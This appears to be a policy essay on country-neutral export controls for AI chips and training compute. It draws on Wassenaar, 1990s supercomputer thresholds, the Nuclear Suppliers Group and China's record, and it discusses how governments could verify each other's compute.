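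The country-neutral wording had some value for the governments that chose it, because it let them use their existing list-based export laws and spared Dutch and Japanese ministers from publicly calling a large customer a threat. But the difference from 1998 was in licensing. Germany could have refused Aixtron's sale but did not want to, whereas in 2023 the Dutch government wanted to refuse some sales and wrote a rule giving itself the power to do so.

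### A rival with a veto

Russia has repeatedly used its veto over Wassenaar's lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls this arguably the most significant problem facing the export control regimes, three of which include Russia. Members have failed to adopt several major proposals for Wassenaar's lists, in discussions that included quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

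Russia, a founding member of Wassenaar, is now under sanctions from other members and has good reason to obstruct new list entries. Any new entry would help those members coordinate controls that they would then apply to Russia. Russia loses little by refusing, since the other members already ban most high-technology sales to it and cannot expel it. CoCom did not have this problem because its targets were never members.

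The members have still agreed on smaller matters. At their meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, equipment for surveying the seabed, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights from the lists because these no longer had military significance, and revised their advice to companies on complying with export controls. None of the updates the chair singled out concerned advanced chips or quantum computers.

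Membership has stalled as well. No country has joined since India in December 2017, and the 2025 plenary only "reviewed the progress" of applications. Russia can block any applicant, but so can each of the other 41 members. The war in Ukraine can explain only part of the delay, because India joined more than four years before the invasion.

The pace is also slow for reasons other than Russia. SIPRI notes that negotiating a new entry often takes a long time even without a veto. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contacts with foreign governments, a sign that the United States, which had proposed the regime in 1993, was losing interest in it.

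### How governments adopted the blocked controls anyway

Members responded to the veto by writing controls into their own laws after agreeing on the text in Wassenaar but failing to adopt it there. In the clearest case, Spain, Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands introduced controls on quantum computers between 2023 and 2024. The controls started at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) if the error rate was low enough, a threshold the five governments did not choose separately.

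The United States followed in September 2024 with controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and other items. It required a licence for almost every destination but exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls. It applied a presumption of refusal to arms-embargoed countries such as China. The technical entries named no country and resembled those of its allies, but the licensing policy openly depended on the buyer's country.

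The EU had more difficulty because its common list depended on the regimes. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) describes the European system as designed for "functioning multilateralism". Without it, governments began adding items to their own national lists. Eventually more than half of the member states had extra controls, and WorldECR reports that the European Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork". If France controlled a machine and another member state did not, a buyer could move it to that state and export it from there. EU law lets one government require a licence for an item on another's national list but does not oblige all 27 to do so.

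EU ministers wanted a common solution. In May 2024 the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed their promise to work on adopting in EU law controls whose formal adoption "is blocked by Russia" (Export Compliance Daily, *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia*, 2024). The legal obstacle was that the Commission can update the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes or under treaties. It has no general power to create its own controls, apart from some on surveillance technology.

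The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the solution. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That phrase brought the commitments within the Commission's powers, even though Wassenaar had not adopted them because its members had not reached consensus. This is a generous reading of the law, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to object, and the regulation took effect on 15 November 2025.

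The EU's update added quantum computers, chip-making and testing equipment, advanced computing circuits, 3D printing machines and other items. The EU numbers these entries in the 500s to distinguish them from entries the regimes have adopted. Britain introduced broadly similar entries a month later, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

The Commission did the same again in its September 2026 update, which combined changes made by three regimes in 2025 with more of these additional commitments (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The update took effect on 20 November. It covers equipment for EUV lithography, for making the masks that carry a chip's pattern and for cleaning single wafers, and it expands the 500-series entry for integrated circuits (AEB, a German software company,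 *Check your material master*, 2026).

The EU therefore now controls some advanced computing chips under entries that name no country. This has little direct effect on the supply of AI chips, because American and Taiwanese companies design and make most of them. It does show that governments can agree on a common technical definition for such chips despite a veto in Wassenaar. But it took the EU more than three years after Russia's invasion to make its first update of this kind.

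SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states adopting controls that they first discussed in Wassenaar. These arrangements avoid the Russian veto by leaving Russia out, so their membership is closer to CoCom's than to Wassenaar's. But members cannot veto each other's sales, as they could in CoCom, so two governments can still decide differently about the same Chinese buyer.

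### What a common list still contributes

Wassenaar's defenders argue that its lists give governments common definitions and a legal basis for acting, not that they decide who gets what. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) still calls the multilateral approach the "first best way" to develop robust controls around the world, although it was published almost two years after Russia began blocking Wassenaar decisions. SIPRI adds that many countries outside the regimes use the lists as a reference for their own laws.

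The war in Ukraine is good evidence for this view. In February 2022 the EU banned the sale to Russia of every item on its dual-use list, which SIPRI describes as a compilation of the export control regimes' lists. Customs officers and exporters already knew what was on it, so the ban could start within days. Russia had been a member of Wassenaar for 25 years and had a say in much of that list. Its former partners turned the list into an embargo against Russia by changing their licensing policy.

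The same embargo also shows how little a common list can do when governments disagree about the buyer. Western parts continue to reach Russian arms factories through intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, according to the briefing that WorldECR summarises. After one night of strikes in October 2025, President Zelensky said Russia had used 549 weapons containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. Many were probably ordinary electronics that no regime lists. But Turkey belongs to Wassenaar and is supposed to control the same dual-use items as Germany. It never joined the sanctions, and Wassenaar's rules did not require it to.

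A government that accepted the legal argument might still question the need for Wassenaar's lists, since like-minded members could agree on definitions among themselves, as they have been doing since 2023, and change their laws to recognise them. SIPRI responds that proposals for alternative groups have gained little traction and the regimes have continued to function. The lack of traction could reflect members' attachment to Wassenaar, or just the difficulty of rewriting 40 export laws. The EU, at least, does depend on Wassenaar, because its member states could use their new procedure only as members of the existing regime.

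Country-neutral lists have therefore helped to restrain buyers when the main suppliers already wanted to refuse them. The EUV entry kept the most advanced machines out of China once the Dutch government had decided to withhold the licence, while the entry covering Aixtron's machine made no difference because Germany was willing to sell. A neutral entry for AI chips would probably work the same way. Some Japanese, Dutch or South Korean officials may now lack the power to refuse Chinese buyers, and the entry would give it to them, but they would still have to be persuaded to use it.

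## Whether a computing threshold can stand for risk

A country-neutral control on AI chips or training runs needs a computing threshold where the American rules use a list of countries. Using one means assuming that a machine or model becomes dangerous above a certain amount of computing power. Governments tried to set such a threshold for supercomputers in the 1990s, but they had to raise it repeatedly and eventually change the unit of measurement.

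### The first supercomputer limits

In the 1980s the United States and Japan made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and they coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they identified by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by US officials, describes how this became unworkable as more companies built fast machines. In 1991 the two governments switched to a performance threshold, which the US Commerce Department published the following year. Under it, a computer counted as a supercomputer if it could perform at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

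MTOPS combined a machine's speed at several kinds of arithmetic and adjusted for the length of the numbers. An exporter could calculate it from the hardware without knowing what the buyer would run.

Ordinary technology soon caught up with the limit. When Bill Clinton visited the Californian company Silicon Graphics after his election, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, published the new limit in *Computers* (1994).

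### A lower and an upper bound

Goodman and his colleagues wanted a method that would give the same answer whoever applied it. They argued that a threshold is useful only if it lies between two bounds.

The lower bound on the threshold is the computing power that a country of concern can get whatever the exporters do. It may build fast machines itself, or buy machines so small, numerous and widely sold that no government can keep track of them. Whichever source provides more computing power sets the bound. If the threshold is below it, companies lose sales without any reduction in the computing power the country can get.

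The upper bound is the least computing power that a dangerous use requires, counting only uses that are not already possible below the lower bound. To find it, the researchers asked people who did military computing what the smallest machine they could manage with was, then looked up its MTOPS. The answer often depended on how soon they needed a result. If a code-breaker needs a key within 24 hours, a computer that takes a month to find it is no use. A threshold above the upper bound lets buyers get a machine powerful enough for the dangerous use.

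Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above it they found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. That left room for a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, by which time no control could restrict either group. They recommended a review at least once a year.

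The upper bound also moves, because the computing power needed for a given job falls as programmers find better methods, though new and more demanding jobs keep appearing. The gap between the two bounds for any particular danger therefore tends to narrow, and a threshold can only delay the danger.

The study's method is clearer than its evidence. The researchers had about three months and admitted that whether a computer can be controlled is partly a matter of judgement. In 1998 GAO criticised the study for offering too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and for not examining what countries of concern could do with them. The second criticism matters more for a measure of risk, because the upper bound was based on what American engineers needed. Another country's engineers might manage with less computing power, or lack the skill to use more.

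### Four tiers of countries

Two months after the study appeared, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set new limits and gave reasons that match the two bounds. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and judged that those of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses.

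They did not apply one limit to everyone, however. They sorted the world into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Limit without an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones |
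| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Exports essentially prohibited |

A 5,000 MTOPS machine could go to a Chinese university without an individual licence but not to a Chinese missile institute. Russia was in Tier 3 when it became a founding member of Wassenaar that July, so American officials were writing the control lists with a country they treated as a risk when applying them.

Officials therefore used the number only to measure the machine, and looked at the country and the buyer to judge the risk.

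### How the limit overtook the dangers

GAO counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, list the computing power behind various military uses, drawing on the 1995 study and its successor. The limit for Tier 3 passed them one after another:

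| Date of change | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | A military use it had passed (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000, civilian users | Designing a strike aircraft (4,000–6,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300, civilian users | Modelling shallow water for submarine design (8,000–9,000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000, civilian users | Modelling turbulence around aircraft (15,500–17,500) |
| October 2000 | 28,000, all users | Simulating a nuclear blast (10,457–21,125) |
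| January 2001 | 85,000, all users | Simulating nuclear weapons in three dimensions (46,000–76,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000, all users | Processing signals from towed sonar (from 120,000) |

The military limit also rose in 1999, from 2,000 to 6,500. Summaries of these changes sometimes differ from the rules. For example, McLoughlin and Fergusson put the Tier 2 limit of early 2000 at 30,000, but the Bureau of Export Administration set it at 33,000.

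A fast computer is not enough for most of these uses. Simulating a nuclear weapon also takes data from real tests, which few countries have. By 2002 the limit no longer separated dangerous uses from harmless ones, because officials had raised it along with the lower bound and had largely stopped asking about the upper one.

They had little choice about the lower bound. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that most new desktop computers in 2001 reached 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Simple addition shows what that did to the 1996 limit of 7,000:

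2 × 6,000 = 12,000

4 × 2,000 = 8,000

Two of the fastest desktops, or four of the slowest, exceeded the threshold. Fifteen of the fastest, with a combined 90,000, would have exceeded even the 85,000 limit that applied for most of that year.

Adding up the speeds of linked machines overstates their combined performance, because they lose time passing data to one another. US government departments disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department told GAO that controls on fast computers no longer worked because countries could link slower ones. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that such a cluster could not do what a single powerful machine could. Both positions are reasonable, since some problems divide easily into separate parts and others do not, and a regulator cannot tell from any single number which kind a buyer has.

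Technology also ended the distinction between military and civilian buyers. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explained that the two limits had rested on a difference between four-processor and eight-processor machines. That difference no longer held because parts had become so easy to buy. In January 2001, the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, leaving China and Russia as the main countries still affected by the threshold.

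Officials were sometimes too quick to call a machine uncontrollable. In March, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the threshold to 190,000. Officials justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten that spring and found that only Unisys was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign availability. An earlier GAO review had found that neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable" was defined in law or regulation. Exporters who stand to gain sales can nearly always argue that the lower bound has risen, so someone has to be able to check their claims.

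### One level for everyone

Wassenaar's list had no tiers and set the same performance level for every buyer. Members agreed on 1 December 2000 to raise that level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002). The United States did not put the change into its own regulations until March 2002.

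By then the United States had relaxed its own controls well ahead of the other members. American companies could sell China a 190,000 MTOPS computer without an individual licence, although Wassenaar still classed anything above 150,000 MTOPS as very sensitive. This was allowed because Wassenaar left licensing decisions to each member. The European Union complained formally that it had not been consulted about an American relaxation, and State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make agreement on other controls harder. The other members accepted the American figure in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

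Wassenaar's country-neutral threshold was simpler than the American tiers but slower to change, and it eventually followed the largest supplier. An AI chip threshold set by consensus would face the same pressure from the United States, Nvidia's home country, and Russia could also veto it.

### A new unit in 2006

By 2005 Wassenaar's members had given up on MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why. The measure counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at because they use it for sound and video, so it overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to identify vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

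The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers and then applies a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The measure multiplies a computer's speed by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Wassenaar members set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. The 0.3 was a rough average of how the two kinds of machine compared on real programs.

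Officials had considered counting processors, but that raised problems of definition. They had also considered including the speed of memory or connections, but that would have required more of the manufacturers' private data. They chose a measure that exporters could calculate. Although the limit named no country, they set it at 0.75 partly because Chinese institutions had already built clusters of ordinary processors powerful enough to rank among the world's fastest computers. Members raised the limit again after their December 2009 plenary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

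In 2006, officials stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers because it was a poor indicator of danger. Companies now train large AI models mostly with that kind of arithmetic, so the American chip rules use total processing performance (TPP), which counts it again. A measure of computing power depends on a guess about which use is dangerous, so it can fail when the dangerous use changes, even if it measures the hardware accurately.

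### Where the bounds lie for AI

The lower bound for an export threshold is the amount of computing a country outside the supplier group can do with its own chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. Huawei's expected chip output for 2026 has more than 27 times the computing power of those H100s, or more than four times if only the chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory count.

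China could not put all of these chips into one training run, since its companies also need chips to serve customers, and linking tens of thousands of them is difficult. But export controls cannot prevent a 10^26 FLOP run in China. A run of 10^27 would take more than a third of Huawei's output for the year, so denying China chips still makes a difference at that scale, and it limits how many runs of any size Chinese companies can do.

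A rule on use would cover Huawei's chips along with everyone else's, so its lower bound depends instead on the largest run that a developer could hide or split into parts that nobody connects. That run is much smaller than what China can do openly, which is one reason a universal use rule could set a lower threshold than an export rule.

New methods of distributed training push this bound up. They let separate machines work on a model for long stretches before comparing results over the internet. In late 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a model of ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines with eight H100s each on three continents. By the usual approximation, that took:

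6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is six times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring, yet each machine had half as many chips as the draft would let anyone keep unsupervised. In 2025 the company used computers around the world to further train a 32-billion-parameter model. These runs still used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. As with the clusters of 2001, it is unclear whether loosely linked machines can do the largest jobs, and the largest developers still build huge sites.

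The upper bound is harder to find than it was in 1995, when Goodman and his colleagues could ask an aircraft designer how much computing power the work took. Nobody can say in advance how much training produces a model that can help build a weapon, because developers discover most of what a model can do by testing it after training.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024 would take an eighth as much, about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it.

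That average may not apply to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements and found that much of the gain came from methods that help most at large scale. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If so, the bound falls quickly for a large company that a regulator can already see, and more slowly for a small group working in secret.

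Distillation moves the upper bound faster still. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, took an open model of 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning copied from one of Google's models. It then beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at 40 per cent of peak speed:

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1,560 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

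That is one ten-millionth of 10^26. The comparison is a little unfair, since the open model had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the Google model an undisclosed amount. A rule could add the open model's training to the total, which would still be below 10^25. Counting the teacher's training too would make no sense, because anyone who learned from a large model's answers would be over the limit.

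The same experiment shows that a model's capability depends on more than training compute. When the researchers made the model reason for longer before answering, its score on one mathematics examination rose from 50 to 57 per cent with no further training. Developers now rely heavily on this extra computing at the time of use. A model just under a training threshold can therefore outperform one just over it if its owner uses more computing to run it.

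Open release lowers the upper bound furthest, because a person who downloads a finished model needs no training compute. Some recent Chinese open models have more than two trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, two trillion parameters fill about 1,000 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, so they could run such a model, though slowly. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a limit on training can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long, unless it also restricts who may publish a model.

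For AI, there is still some room between the bounds at the highest levels of compute, where new abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models. A threshold there can catch an ability when it is new. For abilities that are a year or two old, that room has probably disappeared, as it had for aircraft design by 1996.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this criticism but reply that it counts against using a threshold to decide which models are dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using one only to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute suits that purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against the hardware, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Test results then determine what precautions a model needs.

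The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold. The Act applies to American, Chinese and French companies that offer models in the EU, so it is already a country-neutral rule based on compute.

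A compute threshold can be less accurate if it only selects models for testing than if it decides which models to ban. If the threshold is too low, a harmless model gets an unnecessary test. If it is too high, the regulator misses a dangerous model, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if somebody notices them. Regulation would then depend more on the tests, which would have to be good enough for rival governments to trust the results.

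The top-ten test in China's draft controls would keep up with the frontier without revision, but a model's rank does not show whether it is dangerous. The tenth-best model in 2027 may be able to do far more harm than the best one today.

The filter works less well for exports. Officials can use a country-neutral threshold to choose which chip sales need a licence and so which to examine, but their decision will still depend on who is buying. When a company applies to ship 10,000 chips, the model that the buyer will train does not exist yet, so officials cannot test it. They can look only at the buyer, its owners, its government and what the buyer promises to do. American officials were in the same position in 1996, which is largely why they needed tiers.

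### A neutral definition that caught defenders

If computing power is a poor measure of danger, governments could define the dangerous ability itself. Wassenaar's members tried this in 2013 for "intrusion software". *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces the entry to reports that repressive governments were buying surveillance tools. Roughly, the definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections so it could extract data or take control of how the device runs programs. Members controlled the tools for creating and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

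The entry could also restrict defenders, who need the same knowledge as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. If the researcher is in Boston and the manufacturer is in Seoul, sending the details could count as an export of controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the entry in 2015, the computer security industry protested loudly, and the department withdrew the proposal. Ruohonen and Kimppa add that members had agreed on the entry without much public discussion, and that it could have restricted academic research too.

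In December 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. Their original rule described what the software does, and they had to add a test of why someone is sending it.

An earlier numerical threshold had not worked either. In 1998, Wassenaar members controlled encryption by key length, which is easy to measure. But banks and spies both want long keys to protect their messages, so members could not use key length to tell them apart. Within two years, the EU and the United States had lifted most of their controls on encryption trade with each other.

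AI models that find security flaws combine both problems. Firefox's developers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to repair the browser, and an attacker could have used it just as easily to break in. A capability test would rightly flag the model, whichever country it came from, but the result would not show which partners Anthropic should trust with it.

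## Whether rivals would accept common rules and keep them

Even a well-chosen threshold would do little unless China and the United States both accepted it and each could tell whether the other was complying. Russia's entry into Wassenaar is the obvious precedent for rivals accepting common rules, but Russia joined less than five years after the Soviet Union broke up, when it needed a great deal from the West, more than China does now.

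### Russia in the 1990s and China in 2026

| | Russia, 1993–96 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the rivalry | Washington wanted Russia's reforms to succeed | Each government is trying to beat the other in AI |
| Need for Western technology | High, along with a need for loans | High for the fastest chips, though Beijing limits imports |
| Own supply | Many weapons to sell, but little modern electronics | Slower chips of its own, strong AI models, most of the world's rare earths |
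| What membership offered | A seat among the suppliers and hope of better access to Western goods | A seat, but no promise of better chips |
| What it had to give up | New arms contracts with Iran and some secrecy about sales | Little under an export rule; under a use rule, freedom for its own laboratories and some secrecy |

In March 1996, shortly before the failed plenary in Vienna, the International Monetary Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion to Russia. Western governments strongly influenced that decision, and Moscow had good reason to look like a responsible partner. China does not depend on Western lenders, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals.

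China's need for chips is harder to judge. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who saw a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200. He thought Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips but were probably many years behind. Nvidia's licensed sales that autumn suggest more demand than he described, although China's own import licences have limited purchases. Chinese companies want the chips, but their government seems willing to go without some, so it would probably not concede much to get more.

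It is also unclear what Washington would offer. In an interview during his visit to Shenzhen in November, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its current Blackwell chips in two or three years, once the company had something better (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). By the end of the month he had ruled out Blackwell sales to China, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). Neither position gives China a reason to sign an agreement, because China could get the chips by waiting if the United States releases them as they age, and signing would not help if the United States refuses to sell its best chips whatever China does.

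A neutral export regime like Wassenaar would not change this by itself, because its members can still refuse to sell to one another. The United States could admit China and still deny it Blackwell chips. China would gain a vote on the control list and, if the regime worked by consensus, a veto. Russia has used its veto in Wassenaar since 2022, so American officials have little reason to offer China one.

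### Common rules during the Cold War

Wassenaar was founded after the Cold War, but another country-neutral supplier group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began during it. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Their guidelines, published in 1978, named no target country and required buyers to accept international inspection of what they bought.

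The Soviet Union was still CoCom's main target at the time, so for about 15 years Western governments wrote nuclear export rules with Moscow while running an embargo against it. They could do both because the nuclear rules restrained other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared that more countries would get the bomb, and neither had to give up its own.

The two rivals found it harder to limit their own weapons, but they also managed that before the Cold War ended. Their first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, limited launchers that each side could count from satellites. Moscow first accepted regular American inspections at its missile sites in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The rivals reached agreement in both cases despite their hostility, but for 15 years that hostility restricted the limits to things each side could check from a distance.

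The closest AI equivalent of the nuclear guidelines would be an agreement to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. China and the United States could both want that without trusting each other, and the United States could keep its chip controls in the meantime. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, an obstacle the nuclear guidelines did not face in the 1970s because neither superpower had an industry that gave away reactors. China's draft export controls of October 2026 largely protect open publication.

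### China and the supplier groups

China's record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the best evidence of how it might behave in a compute regime. The group's rules barred most nuclear sales to countries, such as Pakistan, that did not allow inspection of all their nuclear sites, but exempted existing agreements. Weeks before joining in May 2004, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma.

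In 2010 it emerged that China planned to build two more reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan. The United States argued that these needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's permission. China replied that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. Both were running by 2017, and China also built two larger reactors near Karachi. The other members could do little but object, just as the United States had objected when Russia kept selling arms to Iran after joining Wassenaar.

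In 2008 the United States had persuaded the group to exempt a partner of its own from the same rule: India, which had not opened all its nuclear sites to inspection either. The United States did so openly and by consensus, whereas China relied on a generous reading of an old agreement. But both put a strategic partner ahead of the general rule, and the largest members of a compute regime should be expected to do the same.

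China has had less success with the Missile Technology Control Regime, the supplier group for missiles and their parts. In 1992 it promised to follow the group's guidelines, and the next year the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile-related sales to Pakistan. China applied to join in 2004, but the members, who have to agree unanimously, did not admit it at their meeting in Seoul that October. The United States was worried that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology abroad.

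China had already adopted much of the group's list, though. The missile export controls it issued in August 2002 closely followed the regime's annex, and its controls on chemical and biological goods that autumn drew on the lists of the Australia Group, which it has not joined. In December 2024 China combined its dual-use controls into a single list of about 700 items, with categories and codes much like the EU's.

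China is therefore quite willing to use other countries' technical definitions, even when those countries have excluded it from the talks. That makes a shared definition of an advanced chip or a large training run look achievable. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese officials would refuse a sale to a friendly country, which was the problem with Pakistan's reactors and missiles.

### Fast computers and late inspections

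In the 1990s, the United States controlled supercomputer exports but could not check where the machines ended up. IBM's Russian subsidiary, for example, sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The sales attracted attention after Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted in January 1997 that his laboratories had acquired American supercomputers. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

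Russia was well placed to use such machines because the Soviet Union had carried out more than 700 nuclear tests. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that a country with its own test data can use fast computers to run fewer further tests or none, which also helps it conceal its progress. But they point out that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, so it is hard to say how much these 17 computers added.

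In the Chinese case, Sun Microsystems sold a computer to a dealer in Hong Kong, which was under looser American controls than mainland China. Despite the seller's paperwork and the tier system, the machine ended up at an institute in Changsha with links to the Chinese military. Sun got it back in 1997 after the US government intervened.

Congress responded that year by requiring officials to visit each fast computer after it was shipped to countries such as China and Russia. Visits in China needed Chinese consent, which the two governments arranged in June 1998, just before President Clinton went to Beijing. China's trade ministry controlled the visits, and a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox complained that Beijing treated American requests as non-binding. By 2002 American officials were about 700 checks behind, partly because the law required them to visit every machine rather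 than a sample. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that many critics thought the checks ineffective, while others thought the machines too common to be worth controlling.

The two governments agreed on new terms for visits in 2004. In 2007 the Commerce Department introduced its Validated End-User programme, which let selected Chinese companies receive certain American goods without individual licences if they opened their records and allowed American officials to visit. GAO found in a 2008 review that the department had not secured an agreement with China on these visits. The department planned to rely on the 2004 understanding, which was classified, and had only draft procedures for choosing which companies to inspect.

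The stopgap also undermined the programme's purpose. The 2004 understanding required a buyer to obtain an End-User Statement for its shipments, a step the programme was supposed to make unnecessary. Three companies had permission to receive chip-making equipment this way, but by June 2008 only one had received any. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the two governments agreed on proper terms. The Commerce Department refused, saying the existing understanding covered all its inspections.

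So China did accept foreign inspectors in civilian factories in exchange for easier imports, though its own ministry kept a good deal of control. That exchange works only while the buyer wants the goods and trusts the seller to keep supplying them. In August 2025 the US government announced it would withdraw the validated status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, although neither company is Chinese. A Chinese company would have to wonder how long the benefits of admitting inspectors would last.

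All these checks also ran in one direction. American officials visited Chinese buyers, but Chinese officials had no right to see how American factories used their equipment. One-way checks could continue under a neutral export rule but not under a universal limit on training, because China would want to check American laboratories too.

### How governments could check compute

Suppose the two governments agree to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP. To check whether the other is leaving any out, each would have to find the other's chips, visit the large sites and work out what the chips have been doing.

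**A chip register.** Chipmakers would record each chip's serial number, and owners would report every transfer. Inspectors would not need to see every chip, as Congress demanded for computers in 1997. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, a random sample of 300 will probably include at least one of the missing ones:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

A thousand H100s would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, so a sample this small would reveal a diversion well before it grew large enough to matter. Manufacturers already give chips serial numbers, and recent Nvidia chips contain secret keys that can prove their identity. But no register yet covers both countries' chips.

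A register could miss the many chips that smugglers have already brought into China, and a government could leave part of its own factories' output unregistered. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with its purchases of silicon wafers and memory, but that would reveal how many of its chips fail, a figure manufacturers guard closely. A full register would also show how much compute each country's armed forces have bought.

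**Location checks.** A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in ten thousandths of a second, the signal has spent at most half that time going each way:

0.005 seconds × 200,000 kilometres per second = 1,000 kilometres

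If a chip replies quickly enough to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is elsewhere, since the network may just be busy.

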